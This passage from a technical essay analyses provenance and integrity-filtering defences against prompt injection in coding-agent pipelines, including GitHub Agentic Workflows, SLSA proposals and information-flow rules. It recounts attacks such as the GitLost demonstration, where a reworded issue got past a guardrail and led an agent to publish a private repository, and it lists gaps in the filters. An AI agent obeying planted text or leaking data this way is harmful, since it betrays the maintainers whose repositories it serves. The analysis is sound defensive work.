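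TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here properties(e) denotes the properties stated in evidence e, and Cap(source(e)) denotes those its source is entitled to establish. A claim passes only if the trusted properties of its supporting evidence cover everything the claim requires and none of that evidence contradicts it.

Suppose the date library's agent may treat a text as instructions only if it came through a known channel, a maintainer reviewed it and its content is unchanged. For a comment, GitHub's record establishes the channel and a hash comparison establishes that the content is unchanged, but neither can establish the review. If the comment's author writes "approved by both maintainers" at the top, that doesn't establish the review either, because a comment isn't an accepted source for that property. In Koch's strict version, the pipeline rejects any evidence containing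 claims beyond those its profile allows.

### Files that change slowly

SLSA's method works well for instruction files, plugins, tool descriptions and merged code because they stay the same long enough for someone to review them. A pipeline can then use hashes to check that later copies match the reviewed one.

Some developers already verify agent cards, which are files describing an agent and its abilities, much as a consumer verifies a package. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes software that checks a card's signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, and confirms that a public log contains the signing event. It then extracts the commit that produced the card.

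TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that generates code from a written request and signs a record of how it did so. OpenFab keeps the agent's operating instructions in a versioned file beside the code, so people can review changes to the instructions the same way they review code changes. It can require approval from several people and prevents anyone from merging their own change.

Tool descriptions need more work from the maintainers, because a remote server may publish no review history. The maintainers would have to create one by signing the fingerprint of each description they approved, and the agent would then stop whenever the server's operator fixed a typo.

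#### One instruction file

The date library's CLAUDE.md makes a good test case. Suppose the maintainers decide that the agent may follow this file only if it comes from the default branch, at a commit they have both approved. A simplified record might be:

```
item          CLAUDE.md
sha256        9c4e...
channel       default branch of the date library's repository
commit        7fd1...
review        Source Level 4 (two trusted people agreed)
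signature     from a source verifier the project accepts
```

Before the agent starts, the workflow would take these steps:

1. Ask GitHub which commit the default branch currently points to, and use that commit for the whole run.
2. Check the signed record for that commit, including the signer, repository, branch and source level.
3. Take CLAUDE.md from that commit and compare its hash with the record.
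4. Load this copy as the agent's instructions, and put the pull request's files where the agent's software won't load guidance from them.
5. If any check fails, stop before starting the agent.

The SLSA project has a tool that could carry out much of the second step. It verifies a commit and returns the commit's branch and source level. In December 2025, *Add --format json support for verifycommit and audit commands* (ralphbean, 2025) added JSON output, so a workflow doesn't have to extract the level from text meant for people.

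Some of these checks overlap. A Git commit's identifier already depends on the contents of its files, so the separate hash matters mainly if CLAUDE.md passes through a cache or another machine on its way to the agent. The signed record adds evidence that the review rules were in force when the commit entered the branch. The branch alone can't show this, because someone may have switched the rules off temporarily.

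The rule also has to require the current commit. An old version of CLAUDE.md that passed review may still contain an instruction the maintainers later removed as dangerous. If the workflow accepted any reviewed commit, an attacker who could influence which version it used might bring that instruction back, much as Nx's attacker used a flawed workflow from an old branch.

This rule would weaken the configuration-file attacks in GitInject. An outsider could still add a CLAUDE.md to a pull request, but the agent would receive it as part of the proposal under review. Both maintainers could still approve a harmful file by mistake. The rule adds little work for a small project, because the maintainers seldom change the file.

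### Comments, strangers and mixed contexts

An issue comment has no build process to describe. Its author types it or pastes it from elsewhere, and may edit it after a maintainer has approved it. The pipeline can keep later edits from reaching the agent by saving and hashing the approved text and giving the agent only that copy. The approval itself is harder to justify, because a maintainer who has read an issue closely enough to approve it for a labelling agent could have chosen the label in the same time.

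Signing the comment wouldn't help much either, because a signature proves origin but not intent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a similar limit, noting that a credential identifying a running program "authenticates the container and not the content". SLSA has the same limit and openly states that its rules don't address producers who deliberately make malicious software. This exclusion is reasonable for packages, since a company can choose whose software to install. The date library doesn't choose who reports its bugs, so its labelling agent faces deliberately malicious input every day.

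Mixing items in a model's context causes a different problem. A company can leave out a package that fails verification and install the rest. But once a model has read 39 reviewed files and one stranger's comment, any part of its answer may depend on the comment.

SLSA grades a package separately from its dependencies, and copying that convention unchanged for the date library would make this worse. A context assembled by a trusted workflow could earn a high level even if it included the stranger's comment. An agent's context must instead be trusted no more than its least trusted item.

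An agent also chooses what to read as it works. It may open an issue, follow a reference to an older discussion, then search the code for a function mentioned there. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, observe that people can read a conventional service's code to list the calls it makes, whereas a model picks an agent's actions, and their details, during the run. Limiting such an agent to a reading list written in advance would remove much of its usefulness.

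Builds have a milder form of the same problem, and SLSA's format allows for it. According to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, the dependencies in a provenance record can include files that a build fetched while running, if the recording software could observe them. The dependencies field could also list what an agent read. But the record is complete only after the run, so to keep a text from the model, a pipeline has to apply its admission rule at each read.

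### Two suggestions to the SLSA project

*Proposal*, an issue razashariff posted on the SLSA project's GitHub pages in 2026, suggests four levels for agents. It points out that an agent's tools, model and permissions can all change while its code stays the same.

| Proposed level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agent L0 | None: the agent comes from an unknown source |
| Agent L1 | Signed agent code and hashed tool definitions |
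| Agent L2 | Signed provenance from the pipeline that built the agent, and tools pinned by hash |
| Agent L3 | An isolated build, SLSA Level 3 provenance for code, tools, model and configuration, and an identity tied to the build record |

These levels would cover much of what an agent's software loads before it starts. The top level would be hard for most projects to reach on their own. The date library's model runs on a provider's servers, so the project can't hash the weights and would need a signed statement from the provider.

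SLSA's levels don't cover what the agent reads while working. If Cline's triage agent had met every requirement of L3, it would still have received the malicious issue title in its prompt.

The other suggestion, also from 2026, came from the developers of protect-mcp, a program that signs a receipt for each tool call. They proposed that SLSA recognise agent hosts (the software that runs an agent and its tools, such as Claude Code) as build platforms. They pointed out that agents now install dependencies, build packages and run tests without producing any SLSA provenance.

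In their scheme, each tool call corresponds to a build step. Its receipt contains hashes of the call's input, its output and the policy in force, along with the decision to allow or deny the call. Each receipt also includes a hash of the one before it, which makes a deleted or inserted step detectable. In their example, the policy allows an agent to install, build and test a package, then denies its attempt to publish, and a receipt records the denial.

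The developers underestimated SLSA's requirements when they argued that receipts could reach its first two levels immediately and the third with a signing key held in secure hardware. Level 2 requires a hosted platform, but an agent host may be running on a developer's laptop. At Level 3, a hardware key would protect the signature, but the platform must also isolate builds from one another, which a key cannot do.

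SLSA has not adopted either suggestion. The project's board lists the issue about agent levels as done, but the current specification, version 1.2, has only build and source tracks and no levels for agents. The closest thing to an answer came from arewm, a member of the SLSA project on GitHub, who asked in the discussion who would make each claim. tomjwxf (2026), in *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, quotes arewm's view that decision receipts are "driven from a different identity" than the builder's. On that view, a builder shouldn't sign a receipt's contents, because it can't verify them. It can record the receipt's location and expected hash, and the consumer can then check the receipt against the receipt's own signer.

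*docs(decision-receipt): add SLSA Provenance composition via ResourceDescriptor* distinguishes provenance, which covers how an artifact was produced, from a receipt, which covers what a policy layer authorised at a particular call. This division is sensible because a consumer who confused the two might take proof that a build was genuine as proof that someone had permitted each step.

arewm also drafted a way to describe an agent's commits in SLSA's existing provenance format, and published version 0.3 in April 2026. The draft has fields for the agent's model, tools and sandbox policy, for work it delegated to other agents, and for its observed network, file and process activity. The file observations could show that an agent had opened a particular CLAUDE.md. A comment fetched from GitHub would probably appear only as a network connection unless another log captured the text. The draft is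 arewm's own and not part of SLSA.

### Evidence collected for a later decision

Other proposals leave SLSA's levels aside and ask what evidence a pipeline should demand before it accepts an agent's work.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) addresses the problem that a commit shows what changed but not which agent sessions led to the change. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which makes software for storing and distributing packages. In their design, a recorder captures each session's prompts, tool calls and results. When someone makes the commit, the recorder signs a statement that ties the commit to the session logs by hash. The agent can't access the logs or the signing key, so a deceived agent can't alter the record of what it did.

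A gate then examines the evidence before the change is merged or deployed, and blocks the change if the evidence is missing or a log doesn't match its hash. GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so the gate's check has to fail when it finds no evidence.

For the date library, the logs would be most useful after an attack. If the maintainers discovered a malicious issue in October, they could find every session that had read it and every commit those sessions had affected. The signed statement is less specific about reading. It has an optional field for context, and Kainan and Hershman give policies and guidelines as examples of what goes there. Among other things, they want the evidence to show whether the agent saw the material it needed. A maintainer worried about prompt injection wants to know whether the agent saw something it should have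 been kept away from.

A gate could use a fixed rule to look for outsiders' text in the logs. Kainan and Hershman also suggest that a language model could read the logs and judge whether the agent had kept to its task. This adds a new vulnerability, because the logs would include the outsiders' text, and an instruction planted there could target the model as easily as the agent.

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature doesn't prove that the log is complete or that its entries are true, and that a session that bypasses the recorder leaves no log. They describe the design but don't report using it in operation, and they leave real-time protection to future work.

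Koch's framework is stricter about which evidence counts. Test results must refer to the exact version being considered and to the policy in force, and they lapse if something they depended on has changed. The pipeline checks the authorisation again immediately before merging or releasing anything. An SLSA attestation can be evidence of how a package was built, but it can't show that the package meets its requirements or that a person approved it.

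Koch distinguishes a log from a permission, writing that "observation is not admission". However, the framework applies this distinction to the agent's output, and the agent may already have read anything by the time the evidence arrives. The published code passes tests of its internal consistency, but Koch does not present this as evidence of safety in production.

### Attested conditions at the point of action

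*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) deliberately does not restrict what an agent reads or how it reasons. It bases this approach on how institutions treat doctors, who may deliberate however they like but need a valid licence and a patient record before they can prescribe a controlled drug.

Suppose an agent needs to deploy a program. It has no credentials to deploy it and must send a request to a separate service, the hub, which assigns the request a random identifier. The agent collects signed statements from the test system, the review system and a security scanner. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse one from an earlier request. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed policy. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved the code, all review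 comments must be resolved, and the scanner must have found no serious vulnerabilities. The hub deploys the program itself, or issues a narrow permission to deploy it, only if the statements satisfy the policy.

This would protect the date library if an issue led an agent to try to publish a release. The agent could request the release, but it couldn't forge the reviewers' statements. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept and lists several ways the protection could fail. A statement may be out of date by the time the hub acts on it, although a short expiry limits that risk. The source of a statement may also be wrong or compromised, and an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps.

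A wrong statement is a serious risk where one agent reviews another's work. If a planted CLAUDE.md leads a review agent to overlook a flaw, the review system may sign a genuine approval that the hub would have no reason to refuse.

The hub also protects only the actions someone has designated as risky. In Daelman's test of the Gemini CLI workflow, editing an issue was enough to leak credentials, even though it looks like a harmless action. Designating every action would fix this, but collecting several signed statements before each comment would take a lot of time and resources.

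### Recording and refusing

Oswal and Cadeddu write that an authorisation decision has to come before the effect, or "it is not a control but a report". A prompt injection begins to take effect when the text reaches the model. By that standard, a merge gate controls merging but comes too late to control what the agent reads.

| Proposal | What it records or checks | What a pipeline could refuse |
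|---|---|---|
| Agent levels (razashariff) | The origin of the agent's code, tools, model and configuration | To start the agent |
| Agent commits (arewm) | The agent's setup and its observed activity | To accept the commit |
| Process evidence (Kainan and Hershman) | Session logs tied to a commit | To merge, release or deploy |
| Evidence for transitions (Koch) | Evidence about an exact version under a fixed policy | To merge, release or deploy |
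| Attested actions (Salfeld-Nebgen) | Signed statements that an action's conditions hold | To carry out a designated action |
| Decision receipts | Each tool call and the decision on it | To make a tool call, which may be a read |
| Runtime authorisation (Oswal and Cadeddu) | Each action the agent requests | To carry out the action, which may be a read |

Only the last two could keep a text from the model during a run, and only if the project treats reading as an action that needs permission. Oswal and Cadeddu's design allows for this, since one of their examples is deciding which class of record an agent may read. The system blocks any action that no policy permits and shows the operator what the agent tried to do, so the operator can add a rule for next time. If the system also controlled reads, the date library's maintainers would see which sources their agent tried to read and wouldn't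 have to predict them.

Such a decision would still need information about the text's author and review, which neither design supplies by default. Oswal and Cadeddu include the agent's own supply chain as one of their five parts, because a compromised dependency would undermine the other four. That part isn't connected to their live system, while the others are running in private pilots. Their approach also makes every action wait for a decision, and an outage in the authorising service stops the agent.

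Receipts are also an incomplete record of what an agent read. The format in IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft and not yet a standard, includes the tool's name, the decision and the time, but leaves out raw prompts and payloads. An investigator could confirm that the policy had allowed the agent to fetch an issue, but might not know what the issue contained at that moment.

Controls on tool calls also miss text that reaches the model without a tool call. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when it starts, before the model has called any tool, and Cline's workflow pasted the issue's title straight into the prompt. The date library would therefore need to apply its admission rule when the workflow prepares the prompt and the instruction files, and again whenever the agent uses a tool to fetch something else.

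## How can a pipeline filter an agent's reading by author and review?

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running coding agents in pipelines, has an admission rule of this kind, which GitHub calls integrity filtering. The rule applies to what the agent fetches from GitHub as it works. Maintainers describe a job in a Markdown file, and GitHub's tools compile the file into an ordinary workflow. The product appeared as a preview in February 2026 and was generally available by November, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

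The filter ranks a text by its author and the review it has passed, not by its wording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains why. Attackers can reword a planted instruction or split it across several fields, and a screen strict enough to catch every version would also remove a lot of legitimate text.

### How the gateway ranks content

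Suppose the date library's agent asks for a list of open issues. The request goes to a gateway, a program that runs in a trusted container separate from the agent (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). The gateway fetches the issues and gives each one an integrity level. It then removes those below the minimum the maintainers have set and passes the rest to the agent, without indicating that any were removed.

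GitHub defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Content at this level |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and all commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from the repository's owner, members of its organisation and collaborators; pull requests from the repository's own branches; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Content from people who have contributed before, or who are contributing to the project for the first time |
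| `none` | Content from brand-new users and people with no connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Content from accounts on the maintainers' block list |

Maintainers can choose any of the first four as the minimum. If they don't choose one, GitHub applies `approved` in a public repository. In a private or internal repository it applies no filter, so the agent can read what any user has written there. That default makes sense if only employees write there, but some companies automatically copy customers' emails into private issues, so the agent can also read text from outsiders.

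Each item starts at the level its author's standing and merge status give it. The gateway then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs security review", it drops to `none`.
3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, the item rises to `approved`, unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to `approved`, unless it is already higher.
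5. Otherwise it keeps its starting level.

A refusal label therefore overrides an approval label on the same issue, and no label can release a blocked account's text.

Maintainers can also turn on endorsement by emoji. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from someone with at least `approved` standing raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to `none`. If an item has both kinds, GitHub Next gives priority to the disapproval. It is unclear which takes priority when an issue has both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up, because GitHub's numbered rules don't cover reactions and GitHub Next's list doesn't cover refusal labels.

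### Six items from the date library

The date library is public, so each item's starting level depends on who wrote it. Suppose the agent searches the project for anything about leap years and GitHub returns six items.

| Item | Level | Minimum `merged` | Minimum `approved` | Minimum `unapproved` | Minimum `none` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's pull request, merged last year | `merged` | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen |
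| A maintainer's issue planning the next release | `approved` | Removed | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| A stranger's issue that a maintainer gave an approval label | `approved`, raised from `none` | Removed | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| A comment from someone who once fixed a bug | `unapproved` | Removed | Removed | Seen | Seen |
| The anonymous report about 29 February | `none` | Removed | Removed | Removed | Seen |
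| An issue from a blocked account | `blocked` | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The default setting would hide the 29 February report, which is the most useful item on the list. Lowering the minimum to `unapproved` wouldn't reveal it, because the reporter has never contributed to the project. The maintainers would have to admit everyone they haven't blocked, or find the report themselves and label it.

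GitHub recommends a minimum level of `merged` or `approved` for agents that review code. An open pull request can't have the `merged` level, so an agent with that minimum couldn't fetch the pull request it was supposed to review, even if a maintainer had written it. With a minimum of `approved`, the agent could fetch maintainers' pull requests, but it could fetch those from strangers' forks only after a maintainer endorsed them.

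### The levels as sets

The levels are a simplified front for an older security model, decentralized information flow control (DIFC). In this model, every item and every agent has two sets of tags. The secrecy set S records which restricted sources the data came from, and the integrity set I records how far it can be trusted. Two rules compare the sets:

| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read item x if | S(x) ⊆ S(agent) | I(x) ⊇ I(agent) |
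| The agent may write to place y if | S(y) ⊇ S(agent) | I(y) ⊆ I(agent) |

For ranks to work as sets, an item must have the tags of every level up to its own. With simplified tags, an agent whose minimum is `approved` has the integrity set {unapproved, approved}. The merged pull request has {unapproved, approved, merged}, which contains both of the agent's tags, so the agent may read it. The past contributor's comment has only {unapproved}, so the gateway removes it. An agent whose minimum is `none` has an empty set. Every set contains the empty set, so this agent may read anything, and blocking needs a separate rule.

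The write rule is the reverse of the read rule. The same agent may comment on a stranger's issue, which has no integrity tags, but may not write to the default branch, where everything has the merged tag. Otherwise, it could copy unmerged text into the most trusted part of the project.

Secrecy works similarly. Suppose the maintainers prepare security fixes in a private repository whose contents have the tag "private-fixes". To read them, an agent must have that tag in its own secrecy set. A comment on a public issue has an empty secrecy set, so the agent can't post there under the write rule.

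GitHub Next says Agentic Workflows tracks secrecy but doesn't yet enforce it, so integrity filtering can't stop an agent from leaking one repository's contents into another.

The design makes the filter easy to extend. A component called a guard handles the GitHub-specific logic and attaches the tags, and a separate monitor compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. Developers would add a new source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing another guard and leaving the monitor unchanged.

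### What a level can't show

The levels depend on the security of maintainers' accounts. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker posts malicious comments from a hijacked maintainer account, the gateway will rank those comments `approved`. Attackers using the accounts hijacked in the September 2026 campaign would have had less success, even with accounts that had long histories, because an outsider's work on other projects doesn't earn `approved` standing in the targeted project.

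The `approved` level also admits some people who can't change the code. The gateway ranks every member of a company's GitHub organisation as `approved`, even though the organisation may have hundreds of members and only a few who can write to a particular repository. The date library has no organisation, so this wouldn't affect it.

Recognised bots cause a related problem because they can repeat other people's words. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, often quotes a package's release notes in its pull requests. The package's authors wrote those notes, but the text appears under Dependabot's name and so ranks `approved`.

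#### Merged text from outsiders

GitHub's rule gives a merged pull request the highest level even if an outsider wrote it. This is reasonable for the code, since a maintainer accepted it. But the rule also covers the title and description, which the maintainer may have only skimmed. An agent with the strictest setting could therefore still read an instruction that an outsider put in the description.

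A bad change keeps its rank even after maintainers revert it. Git normally reverts a commit by adding a new one that undoes it, which leaves the original in the history. The original is still reachable from the default branch, so it still counts as `merged`. An agent that reads old commits to find out why the parser changed could come across it.

#### Edits after approval

If a stranger edits an issue after a maintainer adds an approval label, the label stays, and the gateway's rules check only for the label. GitHub describes no step that ties the label to the text the maintainer read or removes the label after an edit. A merged pull request's description has the same weakness, because its author can normally edit it after the merge.

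The date library's maintainers could reduce this risk with a small workflow that removes the approval label whenever someone edits the issue, though there would be a short gap between the edit and the removal. Checking the text against a hash of the approved version would be safer, but GitHub has no setting for that.

Strangers can comment on an issue after a maintainer has approved it with a label, and GitHub doesn't state whether the label also raises the level of those comments. GitHub Next's description of the guard suggests that each comment's level depends on its author, which would be safer.

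GitHub checks the standing of anyone who leaves a reaction. It describes no similar check for labels, so a label's value depends on who can apply it. That may include the date library's own labelling agent.

### Text that doesn't pass the gateway

The gateway ranks only the content that passes through it. The issue or comment that triggered the run may reach the agent another way, as it did in Cline's workflow, and the gateway would then not rank it.

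In Agentic Workflows, a separate activation job runs before the agent. GitHub says the job checks authorisation and sanitises inputs, but doesn't say whether it applies the integrity levels. GitHub's reference describes a filter on the results of tool calls, while its *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with agents, describes a filter that removes untrusted items before the agent's context is assembled. Under the reference's description, an issue gets a level if the agent fetches it with a tool, but not if the workflow copies it into the prompt. This matters because the triggering issue is the only text an outsider can be fairly sure the agent will read.

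Setup steps that run before the agent are partly protected. When the maintainers set a minimum level, GitHub routes the calls these steps make with its command-line tool through a proxy that applies the minimum. But the proxy starts before GitHub has read the lists of blocked and trusted users and the approval and refusal labels, so it ignores all four. Suppose the date library runs a spam detector with the minimum at `none` and one account on the block list. If a setup step saves the week's issues in a file for the agent, the file will include the blocked account's posts. Maintainers can also switch the proxy off.

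Files already on the runner, including any CLAUDE.md from an outsider's branch, don't pass through the gateway either. Web pages and other companies' tools would need separate guards. Setting the minimum to `merged` therefore restricts only what the agent gets through GitHub's tools, and the maintainer has to check each of the other routes separately.

### Agents that have to read strangers' text

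The filter is least useful for triage agents, which have to read text from strangers. Attackers are also known to target these agents. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories, including one that went through an issue-triage workflow on a copy of a large documentation project.

GitHub's guide recommends a triage workflow called Repo Assist, which can read more than other agents but take fewer actions. It reads new issues and pull requests, adds labels or comments, and leaves code changes to other agents with a minimum of `approved` or `merged`. Repo Assist can take only the actions its maintainers have declared, so it couldn't open a pull request even if an issue misled it.

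In its guide, GitHub describes Repo Assist as seeing all incoming content, but sets its minimum to `unapproved`, which excludes people with no earlier connection to the project. Repo Assist would miss the 29 February report unless the triggering issue reaches the agent outside the gateway. A project that wants every bug report triaged needs to set the minimum to `none`, where the filter excludes only blocked accounts.

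Passing work between agents can also bypass the filter. Comments that a workflow posts with the job's token normally appear under the account `github-actions`, which GitHub's guide lists among the recognised bots at `approved`. If a triage agent summarises a stranger's issue in a comment, a second agent with a minimum of `approved` could read the summary even though the gateway would have hidden the issue. Because the level depends only on which account posted the comment, not on what the first agent had read, any instruction that survived the summary would have a higher level than its author could have obtained.

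### GitLost

*GitLost*, by Sasi Levi, describes a July 2026 demonstration in which Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, got a workflow in GitHub Agentic Workflows to publish the contents of a private repository. Noma used its own repositories, so the test exposed no other organisation's data. The demonstration raised the question of what the filter had been doing.

The workflow started when a person or an automated rule assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue and could post one comment in reply. It could also read other repositories, including a private one. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive and asked about a file in the private repository. The agent fetched the file and quoted it in a public comment.

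According to Levi, GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but a small change of wording got past them. Accounts differ on which guardrail failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the failure to GitHub Copilot, which refused the instruction until Noma reworded it. mcp.directory's *GitLost* attributes it to a separate job that scans the agent's output for threats, and quotes a workflow file that names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. In both accounts, a model judged a text by its wording, which is the approach integrity filtering was meant to supplement.

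#### Was the filter active?

The workflow file includes a guard whose minimum integrity level and list of permitted repositories are placeholders that GitHub filled in when the workflow ran. The file therefore doesn't establish that the filtering was active, although mcp.directory concludes that it was. The settings mcp.directory quotes from the workflow's source don't specify a level. GitHub's documented default for a public repository is `approved`, which would normally remove a stranger's issue if the agent fetched it through the gateway.

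The issue may have reached the model because the level at run time was lower than `approved`, or because the workflow copied the text into the prompt, bypassing the gateway. The researchers may also have posted it from an account with enough standing in their own repository that the filter correctly let it through. The workflow file doesn't show which of these happened. Noma's test is good evidence that the agent would leak private data once it had read the issue, but weaker evidence that a stranger's issue would get past a filter set to `approved`.

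The filter couldn't have protected the private file itself, because GitHub ranks everything in a private repository as at least `approved`, and the gateway lets that content through. Limiting which repositories the agent could read would have protected it. GitHub offers that setting, but by default the agent can read every repository the token can reach.

#### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows. Several developers disagreed in comments on Noma's test issue. They pointed out that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and that the researchers had created a broader token and given it to the agent themselves. GitHub's documentation already advised limiting access to the repositories a workflow needs. On this reading, GitLost is the project's mistake, as it would be if a conventional pipeline ran strangers'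 code with access to secrets.

mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that real organisations probably have similar tokens because one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones. That is plausible, though neither side has counted them. SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* quotes Levi giving a similar reason for the danger: organisations give one agent access to many repositories so that it has context, then let it read text from the public.

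The token in the researchers' configuration let the agent reach the private file, but the product also played a part in publishing it. The agent had permission to post a comment, and in the configuration mcp.directory examined, nothing checked whether the comment contained data from another repository. DIFC's secrecy rule would have blocked the comment, because a public issue has no tag for the private repository. GitHub had designed that rule and was already tracking the tags it needs, but had not enforced it.

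The programmer Simon Willison had already described the same kind of leak in 2025, when a public issue led an agent using GitHub's tool server to reveal the names of a user's private repositories.

Noma notified GitHub before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation. Soon after the disclosure, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning or answered The Register's questions. Forkast reports that GitHub later updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no security advisory or public statement.

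### Simpler gates

GitHub's tool server also has a less flexible filter called lockdown mode. In a public repository, it shows the agent only items from people with push access, meaning those who can change the code. Someone who belongs to the organisation but can't write to the repository would pass the `approved` filter but fail this one. Maintainers can't use a label or reaction to admit a single stranger's issue in lockdown mode. A workflow that turns it on also fails unless the maintainers have stored a suitable token as a secret. GitHub advises turning it off for triage, spam detection and public reports, since those jobs require text from all users.

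Anthropic's action for Claude Code and OpenAI's action for Codex have a different kind of check, on who may start the agent. By default, both allow only people with write access to the repository. Maintainers can allow others by name, or use a wildcard to allow everyone, as OpenAI did in its own labelling workflow. The check doesn't cover what the agent reads once a maintainer has started it, as the tool-server flaw in Claude Code Action showed.

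| Gate | What it checks | Can a maintainer admit one stranger's issue? | What can still reach the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity filtering | Each item's author, merge status and endorsements | Yes, with a label or reaction | Approved text that its author later edited, and text from outside the gateway |
| Lockdown mode | Whether each item's author has push access | No | Anything posted from a maintainer's hijacked account |
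| Caller check | Who started the run | Yes, by starting the agent on it | Strangers' text in whatever the agent reads after a permitted start |

The caller check and the filters work well together. The check stops strangers from starting runs and using up the project's budget, and a filter limits what the agent reads in the runs that maintainers start. An agent that drafts the date library's release notes from merged changes would lose almost nothing it needs under a caller check and a filter with a minimum of `merged`.

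The effect of filtering on other jobs is harder to judge. GitHub's guide says a minimum of `approved` can shrink an agent's context dramatically in a busy public repository, which would save money, but it gives no figure. No published measurement seems to exist of how much useful work an agent loses when the gateway filters its reading. The closest result is GitInject's test of running the agent only for trusted authors, which prevented one of five legitimate tasks.

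Silent removal could make the loss hard to notice. If a maintainer asks whether anyone has reported problems with leap years, an agent that can't see the 29 February report may answer that nobody has. The gateway logs each removal with the tool, the author and the reason. GitHub Next suggests starting at `approved`, reading the log and adjusting the level. The maintainers would find the anonymous reporter's name in the log, but they would have to open the issue to learn what the agent had missed.

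## Can provenance be tracked after the model has read the text?

Once an agent has read a stranger's comment, a pipeline can't trace the comment's influence by searching the agent's output for the same words. Suppose someone writes in the date library's tracker that one of the parser tests fails at random and isn't worth running. An agent that reads this may later write a fix and skip that test. The commit contains none of the comment's words, but without the comment the agent would have run the test.

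*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that provenance becomes hard to track after a model has read a text. The model can reword the text and keep its meaning, so a search for copied phrases finds nothing. The text can change which action the agent takes without appearing in the action. The agent can also save the text in its memory and act on it days later, in a run that never opened the original source.

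*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. The researchers conclude that, for now, a pipeline can only treat everything the model produces as possibly influenced by everything it read beforehand. The taint rules for workflow files, described earlier, do the same with a yes-or-no mark.

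### The least trusted input sets the level

Computer scientists worked out how to apply this assumption in the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model gives every value in a program a security class and lets data flow only in the directions that an ordering of the classes permits. K. J. Biba's 1977 model covers trustworthiness and forbids low-integrity data from influencing an action that requires high integrity. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) apply this to agents by treating a step as "no more trusted than its least trusted dependency".

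In symbols, let I(x) be the integrity level of x. If a result y depends on the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then:

I(y) = min(I(x₁), I(x₂), …, I(xₙ))

Secrecy works the other way round, so a result is as secret as its most secret input. Where integrity is recorded as a set of tags, as in GitHub's gateway, the intersection replaces the minimum, so a result keeps only the tags that all its inputs share.

Suppose the date library's maintainers number GitHub's levels from 0 for `none` to 3 for `merged`. The agent's context holds forty items: 39 files from the default branch at level 3, and one stranger's comment at level 0. The minimum is 0, so everything the agent produces from then on has level 0. Another thousand reviewed files would not raise it. If the maintainers have set a minimum level for each action, the comment changes what the agent may do:

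| Action | Minimum level | With the 39 files | After the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply on a public issue | 0 (`none`) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open a pull request with a fix | 2 (`approved`) | Allowed | Refused |
| Apply a label that counts as approval | 2 (`approved`) | Allowed | Refused |
| Push to the default branch | 3 (`merged`) | Allowed | Refused |

Under Biba's approach, the agent can read anything, but reading an item with a lower integrity level lowers the agent's own level, which may take away some of its permissions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) calls this a "low watermark" policy. GitHub's gateway instead keeps the agent's level fixed and removes any item that would lower it.

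The rule is crude because it ignores how much the comment influenced the agent. A comment containing only "thanks" removes as many of the agent's permissions as one containing an attack. The rule also blocks legitimate work. If the maintainers ask for a fix to the 29 February bug, the agent has to read the anonymous report to learn which dates fail, but then it can't open a pull request with the fix. The maintainers could lower the minimum for pull requests to 0, but then the rule would no longer protect them there.

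*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Several newer systems keep the minimum rule but reduce its drawbacks by controlling which part of the agent receives the text.

### Planning before reading

One way is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. Simon Willison proposed in 2023 to split the work between a model that has tools but never sees untrusted text and a model that reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this split into a program. If a maintainer of the date library asked it to label the new issues, it would take these steps:

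1. The planning model sees only the maintainer's request and writes a short program that fetches the issues, chooses a label for each and applies it.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and fetches the issues.
3. The second model reads an issue and returns a label.
4. The interpreter checks where the label came from against the policy for the labelling tool, then applies it.

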